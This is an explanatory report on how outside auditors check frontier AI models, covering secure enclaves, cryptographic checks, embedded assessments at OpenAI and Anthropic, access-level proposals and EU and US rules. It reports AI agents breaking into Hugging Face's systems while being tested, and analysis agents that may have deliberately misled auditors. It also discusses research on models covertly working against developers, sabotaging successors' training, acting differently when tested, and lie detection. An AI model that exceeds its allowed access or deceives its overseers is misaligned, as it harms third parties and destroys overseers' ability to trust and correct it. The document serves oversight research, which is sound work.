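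Google protects TPUs in Private AI Compute, its system for processing personal data with Gemini. According to InfoQ (2025), the system uses an AMD-based enclave for work on both CPUs and TPUs. According to a technical brief from Google, the protection covers TPUs from the sixth generation onwards. These machines run only software that has passed attestation, and administrators can't access running programs. The machines also check one another's attestations and encrypt the data they exchange, which matters for models that need many chips.

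The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing this system. The review covered the hardened TPU platform but not the AMD-based enclave platform, which is also part of the protection.

Google's TPUs have some of the same features, but Google built those features for its own service, Private AI Compute, which protects users' data from Google's staff. The service doesn't let an outside auditor load secret tests and run them on a model. Auditors currently have better options for that on Nvidia's chips. Guo and colleagues warn that extending GPU-style enclaves to systems based on TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia chips or Huawei's Ascend would require costly redesign.

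### Trusting the chip maker

Both methods can leave the auditor relying on the chip maker, though this is a smaller problem for recomputation. An auditor who runs the reference copy on an Nvidia GPU depends on Nvidia's closed libraries, but can repeat the calculation on another make of chip and investigate any large difference. With an emulator, the auditor doesn't need a GPU at all.

An auditor who uses an enclave has only the chip maker's signature to rely on. If the secret keys leaked, or the maker issued a certificate for a fake chip, an attestation would prove nothing. The lowest layers of the enclave's software are also closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them and compare the hashes.

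Trask and colleagues reply that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to deceive an auditor, and usually have little reason to. They add that the closed layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them for one particular audit. The attestation also shows which version of these layers the chip is running, so an auditor can reject versions with known flaws.

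The first of these arguments depends on who makes the chip. In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, but Nvidia made the GPU. If the same test ran on a TPU, Google would be the developer, the cloud company and the chip maker, and could carry out a deception without another company's help. Amazon is likewise both the cloud company and the enclave maker in the Nitro prototype. An enclave offers the least protection against such a deception when it is on the developer's own chip, however well the company designed it.

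Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several makers, so that people can rely on whichever one they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model's weights or the audit questions.

Another option is to combine the two methods. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the developer runs the model at full speed on ordinary accelerators, records the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers, and gives the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some groups at random, and a CPU enclave recomputes them with the real weights and compares the results, allowing for rounding. Each group is small enough to fit in the enclave's memory, and the weights stay hidden. The accelerator doesn't need an enclave, so the method could in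 principle work with TPUs or Trainium chips, although Jin and colleagues tested it with CUDA. The customer still has to trust the maker of the CPU.

Guo and colleagues designed a system that doesn't need trusted hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and the developer then has to prove mathematically how far the model's scores on those requests were from those of a full-precision version. Such proofs are far too slow to produce for every answer. An earlier system took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. But a few thousand random checks can be enough to catch a developer that cheats on a tenth of its requests, and Guo and colleagues found that their system slowed the server by about 1% overall. The auditor needs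 neither the weights nor any particular chip, but the developer has to agree to produce the proofs.

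## Auditors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Recomputation and secure enclaves help an auditor check a model from outside the company. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting auditors work inside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in its offices. The model already runs on the developer's systems, so an embedded auditor doesn't have to port it or find suitable chips.

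Other fields have similar arrangements. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room, workstations and read-only access to its systems. In patent cases before one federal court in California, experts read a company's source code on its secured computers and can't take copies away.

Outsiders have mostly tested frontier models through an API. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, did so in early 2026 when it studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies don't all use the same chips, but this didn't affect METR because each company ran its own models. In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks testing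 some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The researchers had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

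They couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The three also had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for datasets. They started with about 80 transcripts of the agents' work and ended with about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long.

Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they relied mainly on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident and was made by OpenAI, the company they were auditing. The researchers used about $400,000 in API credits provided by OpenAI, or more than $20,000 per person per day. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them a way around safety filters that had interfered with the analysis. METR warned that the agents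 were often unreliable and said it couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled the researchers.

The researchers would have benefited from a working copy of the main model, complete data from the start and more time. They didn't need their own chips or software ported to other chips, because OpenAI ran the models they used for the analysis.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR broader, employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They also have company hardware and a place to work.

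Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

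Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

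METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. That month OpenAI published principles for its outside assessors, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. The principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

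The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms.

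| Auditor | Subject | Models and data | Tools and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI provides tools and compute |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture problems such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning text, selected tests and past transcripts | Some of Transluce's own tools; OpenAI provides devices and infrastructure and pays for compute |
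| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR chooses its experiments within agreed resources |
| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Internals of OpenAI's models | Goodfire's own platform |

METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring.

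Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo calls its right to describe such conditions "meta-transparency".

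Transluce was due to start in early December. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which had to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined. At least one of the models exists only inside OpenAI, and Transluce may not publish results for such models. It will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

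Goodfire's agreement is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it. By that description, Goodfire is closer to a consultant than to an auditor who checks a developer's claims for the public.

### The developer's tools and the auditor's

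An embedded auditor doesn't have to port the model, but the auditor's own tools still have to work on the developer's systems.

Tools that only read text should be fairly easy to move to a different system. On their first visit to OpenAI, the three researchers in the Hugging Face investigation had AI agents build software for browsing the transcripts. Such a tool doesn't depend on the chip that produced the text. Transluce's tests should also be easy to move if they only send prompts and score the replies.

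Goodfire has a harder task because its platform has to extract activations from OpenAI's code. A hook written for a standard PyTorch model may not work with a custom version that splits each layer across many chips. OpenAI used PyTorch for gpt-oss, so Goodfire may at least find a familiar framework. A team embedded at Google would need tools that work with JAX on TPUs. Adapting tools to the developer's stack is usually less work than porting a frontier model, and the developer's engineers can help.

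This help also makes auditors dependent on the developer, which often chooses the records they see. The Hugging Face investigation shows how an auditor can check for gaps. OpenAI had given the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack, and a separate copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. The researchers took a random sample of the messages and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three, so most of the relevant transcripts were probably missing. OpenAI then supplied another set of about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 messages, they found the likely author of 99.

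It is unclear how much time auditors lose to unfamiliar internal tools. In its account of the process, METR describes delays from usage limits, safety filters and questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, but does not say how long its researchers spent learning OpenAI's tools. Apollo and Transluce have so far only announced their pilots. Setup would take up a larger share of a short assessment. If it took one week, Transluce would lose about 17% of its six weeks, and Apollo about 6% of its four months.

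Charnock and colleagues expect auditors who already know a developer's systems to respond faster to an incident, which is one reason they recommend continuous assessments. They also note that setting up the auditors' access takes time from the developer's engineering, security and legal staff, although much of this work resembles normal employee onboarding.

Alternatively, the developer could build a copy of its internal environment for auditors to use remotely. Charnock and colleagues doubt this would work well. Developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions, so the copy would soon be out of date, and the auditor would struggle to verify that it matched the original. Remote access also means sending credentials over the internet, where attackers could steal them.

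Working on the original system would also help auditors find faults like Anthropic's in 2025. An embedded auditor with access to the servers that handle customer requests could find out which chip processed a request and compare the answers from TPUs with those from GPUs. The assessments described here cover the behaviour of models, the developer's own tests and monitoring, and the pace of AI research, and none is meant to find such faults.

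### Why outsiders can't rerun the results

An embedded auditor's results usually depend on models and records that stay with the developer, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can repeat a published test of an open-weight model.

METR published many details of its methods in the Hugging Face investigation, including the patterns it used to sort the agents' messages. Outsiders can look for mistakes in these methods, but they can't apply them without the data. They also can't see how the main model would behave under different conditions, since OpenAI has deactivated it. METR itself couldn't rerun some early experiments on the full set of transcripts, and it no longer remembers some of the searches it ran on its first visit.

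OpenAI replicated one of METR's analyses. It took about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them to the first 285 transcripts. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for messages the search had missed. METR's figure was three out of 15, or 20%, which is compatible with OpenAI's result given METR's small sample. The replication makes METR's finding more credible, especially since it confirmed a gap in the data OpenAI had provided. But a developer has less reason to publish a replication that makes it look worse, and nobody outside OpenAI could have done one instead.

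EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thinks repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

How much an auditor loses by working outside the company depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks and varied what the networks could access. When the task was to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, more queries helped much more than access to the classifier's internals. An outsider can do such an audit through an API, and others can repeat it.

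Access to internals mattered more for detecting lies. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and measured success by AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so an auditor might need only a small part of what full white-box access provides. But even with all the data and activations, the average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the detectors had not seen in training.

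Embedded auditors can make some of their results easier to check. Transluce may publish results only for released models, so outsiders could put the same questions to those models through OpenAI's API if Transluce publishes the questions and OpenAI still offers the same version, but they couldn't see the raw reasoning text. For an unreleased model, the auditor could record a hash of the weights, the software version and the settings behind each result. A second team could later repeat the test inside the company and confirm that it was using the same model. The four OpenAI pilots cover different subjects, so they won't automatically check one another's results in this way.

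### How much access is enough?

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argues that good outside testing is impossible unless evaluators are embedded in the company. It criticises the usual practice of testing only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a new model internally. For instance, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo points out that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model, and an outsider with an API can't examine those. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

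This argument is strong for risks that arise during training and internal use, but weaker for questions such as whether a released model will help with a cyberattack, which an auditor can often study through an API. It also has little to do with chips. Even if OpenAI handed over a model's final weights and they ran perfectly on the auditor's computers, the auditor would still lack the earlier checkpoints, the training records and any view of how the company had used the model.

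Apollo asked for access equivalent to an employee's, but its own pilot at OpenAI has narrower rules. Transluce also acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI chose four good partners and deserves credit for acting when nobody had forced it to. He concludes that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise and appear to be a retreat from it, but he hopes OpenAI will use them as a step towards fuller access.

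Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees are important because they "help you find your blind spots". An auditor who doesn't know the company's software may depend on employees even more, since they can often quickly explain a log or a tool.

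OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can request an official statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why the company promised employee-like access in September and offered less in November.

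Both companies chose to admit these auditors, and auditors need to stay on good terms with them. In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR let each company withdraw without public notice until that company approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents. It stands by its conclusions in both cases.

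Charnock and colleagues propose firmer terms, under which auditors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers would give a reason whenever they refuse a request. Auditors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and developers could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

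## What auditors need and what the rules promise them

The auditors inside OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their access with each company. Auditors with less influence would have to rely on rules, and lawmakers need to know which kinds of access make a difference before they can write good ones. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026 by varying three of an auditor's resources together.

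### Access, queries and probe size

For each of three tasks, the researchers trained probes, small neural networks that stand in for the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

| Task | Audited models | Queries | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
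|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Spot responses the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Spot lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one layer |

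In the first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 to 100 queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sampling error helps explain why queries matter so much. Suppose the predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the auditor divides n queries equally between the groups. The error of a simple estimate is then about

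2 × 0.3 / √n,

or 0.30 with 4 queries and 0.06 with 100. Looking at the model's hidden layers does little to reduce this error.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers picked a similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. Probes that saw only the predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The layer closest to the output added another 0.06 and the layer closest to the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

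A developer could easily change one answer to deceive an auditor who uses its API, but would find it harder to fake a consistent set of activations. However, these classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the gains might be quite different for a language model.

The averages for lies combine very different results from different models. With only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access raised the AUC by 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

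The probes could not detect some unfamiliar kinds of lies. When the models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training transcripts usually made this problem slightly worse, and a probe 25 times as large improved the average AUC on unseen lies by only 0.03. An auditor would probably gain more from varied examples of lying than from more of any one of the three resources.

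Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the size of the probe, but in most discussions of audits the word refers to accelerators. Their largest probes would take up a few megabytes at most, and an ordinary computer could train them. The Llama model they probed has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The researchers had to run this model to collect its activations, but they didn't vary the resources used for that step or measure what happens when an auditor lacks suitable chips.

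Their results do suggest a way to avoid the chip problem. The lie detectors used each layer's activations averaged over a whole reply. For this Llama model, one layer's averages for 3,000 replies would take up

3,000 × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 49 MB.

A developer could send the activations as a file, and the auditor could train the detector on a laptop. The auditor would still need a way to check that the activations were genuine.

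### What auditors say they lack

Earlier studies asked auditors and researchers what they need. Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated what access researchers need to study closed models, and divided it into types such as sampling, inspection, fine-tuning and modification. Hurel and colleagues quote them as saying there was "little clarity" about which functions would be most useful to researchers. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and surveyed 390 audit tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but gaps in areas such as discovering harms. Both studies predate the embedded pilots, and neither was about chips.

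Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts in workshops and individually. They cite a September 2025 UK government paper that reported that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". The paper attributed this to commercial secrecy, security and privacy risks, and AI companies' lack of established practices for sharing information.

Time is another problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

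None of these complaints is about chips, which is some evidence that lock-in is a minor problem in practice. But auditors who work through a developer's API would rarely notice lock-in, and the people it affects most may be those who never attempted an audit because they couldn't run the model.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

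| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the auditor learns about how it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including earlier versions and versions without safety training; read its raw reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt and the tools the model can use | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it picks tokens, and see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings for tools, data access and sampling | At least 20 business days |
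| AL3 | Read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune with a custom objective and inspect the filters directly | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the audit. They think developers can clearly achieve AL2. In January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models may now be an example.

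The levels cover sampling settings but not the chip, the inference engine or its version. So an AL2 auditor might learn about a repetition penalty like the one in Ollama, but not about the extra start token that lowered Llama's maths score far more. Adding the engine's name and version to AL1 would help and reveal much less than the model's activations do.

Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but list "compute/inference infrastructure" as a separate type of access. It covers the design of the servers that run the model, and the specifications of the hardware, network, power and cooling. Auditors would get details of how the servers are configured at AL2, and full access to the infrastructure and its specifications at AL3.

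The table also rates each type of access against eight security risks, though Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. For infrastructure access, it rates two risks as high: theft of an auditor's credentials and access that remains open after the audit. It gives a low rating to the risk that a rival could use the information to rebuild the model's capabilities, even though the auditor would learn about the hardware the model requires. An auditor who needs only the name of the chip and the software version doesn't need a login to the servers, so the two high ratings wouldn't apply. Developers may still object for commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, considers some information about its compute commercially sensitive.

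### Paying for more assurance

Brundage and colleagues also proposed levels, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), but based them on how confident an auditor can be about a whole company.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can check about computing | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Little; the auditor mainly uses an API | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Records of how the company allocates its computing power | $1 million or more |
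| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed records of computing use, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Proof from the hardware of what it ran, inspections at short notice and destructive tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 in API credits, as much as they estimate some entire AAL-1 audits would cost.

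At AAL-1, an auditor can do most of an audit without knowing what chip the model runs on. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the public uses the model they examined, so they would need to know how much chips and inference engines can change the results. At AAL-4, auditors would have to inspect the chips, including for signs of tampering. The proprietary designs of GPUs and TPUs would be a serious obstacle, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a chip contains only what its maker intended.

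Brundage and colleagues also want developers to give auditors enough computing power for tests and reruns, and technical support with operating audit tools. This support is especially useful for embedded auditors who bring their own tools. Brundage and colleagues include the hardware configuration in their list of records that an auditor might see.

AEF-1, the standard Transluce is using to describe its pilot, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An auditor studying activations could use this wording to ask for them, but a developer could disagree about what is sufficient. The standard also recommends that developers share system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities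 where relevant, and that they let auditors fine-tune the model if its users can.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) goes further than these proposals because developers who sign it commit to following it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025.

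The final Code's chapter on safety applies to models whose capabilities could pose risks across the EU. Signatories must have outside evaluators test these models. They are exempt if they can't find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, or if the model is at least as safe as an earlier, acceptable one. The think tank interface had recommended only an exception similar to the first, with a four-week search.

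Differences in chips and software could affect whether a model qualifies for this second exemption. The new model must not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, but changing only the inference engine can move a model's score by about a point. The same new model could therefore qualify or not depending on which software the developer uses to run the two models. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors, but developers can apply it sensibly only if they know how large these differences are.

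When the exemptions don't apply, evaluators must have:

- adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and raw scores where appropriate
- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests
- "adequate compute budgets" for long tests, parallel runs and reruns
- "adequate engineering budgets and support", including for finding and fixing software bugs that make a model look less capable.

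The last item is the strongest commitment in the Code for an auditor using an unfamiliar stack. A missing kernel, a wrong number format or an extra start token could lower a model's score, and the auditor could ask for help with any of them. Developers also must not store or analyse the auditor's inputs and outputs without permission. An auditor using the developer's servers would struggle to check this without something like a secure enclave.

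The Code is weaker on documenting the stack. It requires tests to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. A developer can demonstrate this by giving the EU's AI Office details of the "computational environment", but may instead rely on a successful reproduction by an outsider or on public APIs. This part of the Code does not specifically entitle outside evaluators to those details.

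Another potentially useful provision requires tests to represent how the model behaves in the real world. One way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from real-world use. If an auditor tests a model on Nvidia GPUs and the developer serves it to the public on TPUs, the chip is arguably one of those differences.

The Code is also used to assess companies that have not signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the Code's provisions on outside evaluators to compare eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

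### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other suitable technical means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

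An API gives the experts a model that already works. Source code alone would be much less useful, because to run Gemini from it they would also need the weights and either TPUs or a version of the code ported to other chips. "Other suitable technical means" could presumably include supervised work on the developer's own systems, but the Article does not mention hardware or engineers' time.

The Act separately requires developers to document the infrastructure and tools needed to integrate their model into other systems, and the AI Office can ask for this information. For a closed model, though, the documentation may list only an internet connection and an API key, which would not help an expert investigate a compiler fault.

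Article 92 helps only the Commission and the experts it appoints. Other auditors still depend on the Code or a private agreement.

### Bills in the United States

US law currently gives auditors less help. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger this duty.

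The FRONTIER Act has been cited as one attempt to require audits at the federal level. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

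Those government evaluators, like METR's team at Anthropic, would not have to port the model. Under the other two bills, whether evaluators had to port it would probably depend largely on how the new regulator organised the evaluations.

### Four things an auditor might ask for

Auditors who can't easily run a model themselves might ask the developer for a working model, documentation of its chips and software, help from its engineers, or reference outputs to check a port against. The proposals and European rules cover these to different degrees.

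| Source | Working model | Documentation of chips and software | Engineers' time | Reference outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues (proposal) | Through an API or on site | Sampling settings, but no chip or engine version | Not in the levels | Full internal test transcripts at AL3 |
| Hurel and colleagues (proposal) | At the same three levels | Server configuration at AL2, hardware details at AL3 | Not listed as a type of access | Test results |
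| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | API at AAL-1, white-box access at AAL-3 | Hardware configuration among possible records | Support with audit tools | Logs from earlier tests |
| EU Code (for signatories) | Adequate access | One optional way to show the AI Office that tests are reproducible | Adequate support | Past test results, where appropriate |
| AI Act (for the Commission) | API or other technical means | Source code and technical documents on request | Not specified | Not specified |

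None of these rules specifically requires the reference outputs most useful for checking a port, which are token probabilities and activations for the auditor's own prompts, recorded on the developer's chips. Old transcripts and test results are less useful because the developer chose the prompts and may not have saved any activations. A rule requiring these recordings would be fairly easy to write, and the auditor would not need access to the developer's servers.

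The rules also don't require a developer to supply a software stack that runs on the auditor's own hardware. This matters mainly for open-weight models, whose auditors may need a missing kernel or a clear description of an unusual number format.

### Security and staff time

Developers' main objection to wider access is that secrets could leak. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and could misuse a version without safety training. An auditor who works for several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues cite the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

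Charnock and colleagues reply that auditors can work without a copy of the weights. Developers can also use temporary accounts, record what auditors do and require non-disclosure agreements. This is a good answer to the LLaMA example, which is mainly an argument against handing out copies.

Staff time is harder to deal with, because a developer may not have enough experienced engineers to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest following common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and appointing one person to coordinate each audit. Neither measure would much reduce the work of adapting an auditor's tools to the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs, partly because companies often undergo outside assessments voluntarily. But a company that volunteers can choose an assessment that suits it, so voluntary assessments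 are weak evidence of what a broader one would cost.

While the Code was a draft, industry critics objected to expectations that developers give evaluators computing power, engineering support and largely unrestricted access on request. They argued that this went far beyond existing practice and that the Code should allow different approaches. The final version still requires computing power and engineering support, but only in "adequate" amounts, which leaves room for dispute. interface argued that mandatory assessments would lower costs by bringing more evaluators into the market, which would especially help smaller developers.

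The requirement also covers few companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs said they drafted the safety chapter assuming its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Most of these are likely to be large enough to assign a few engineers to an audit, and the Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help.
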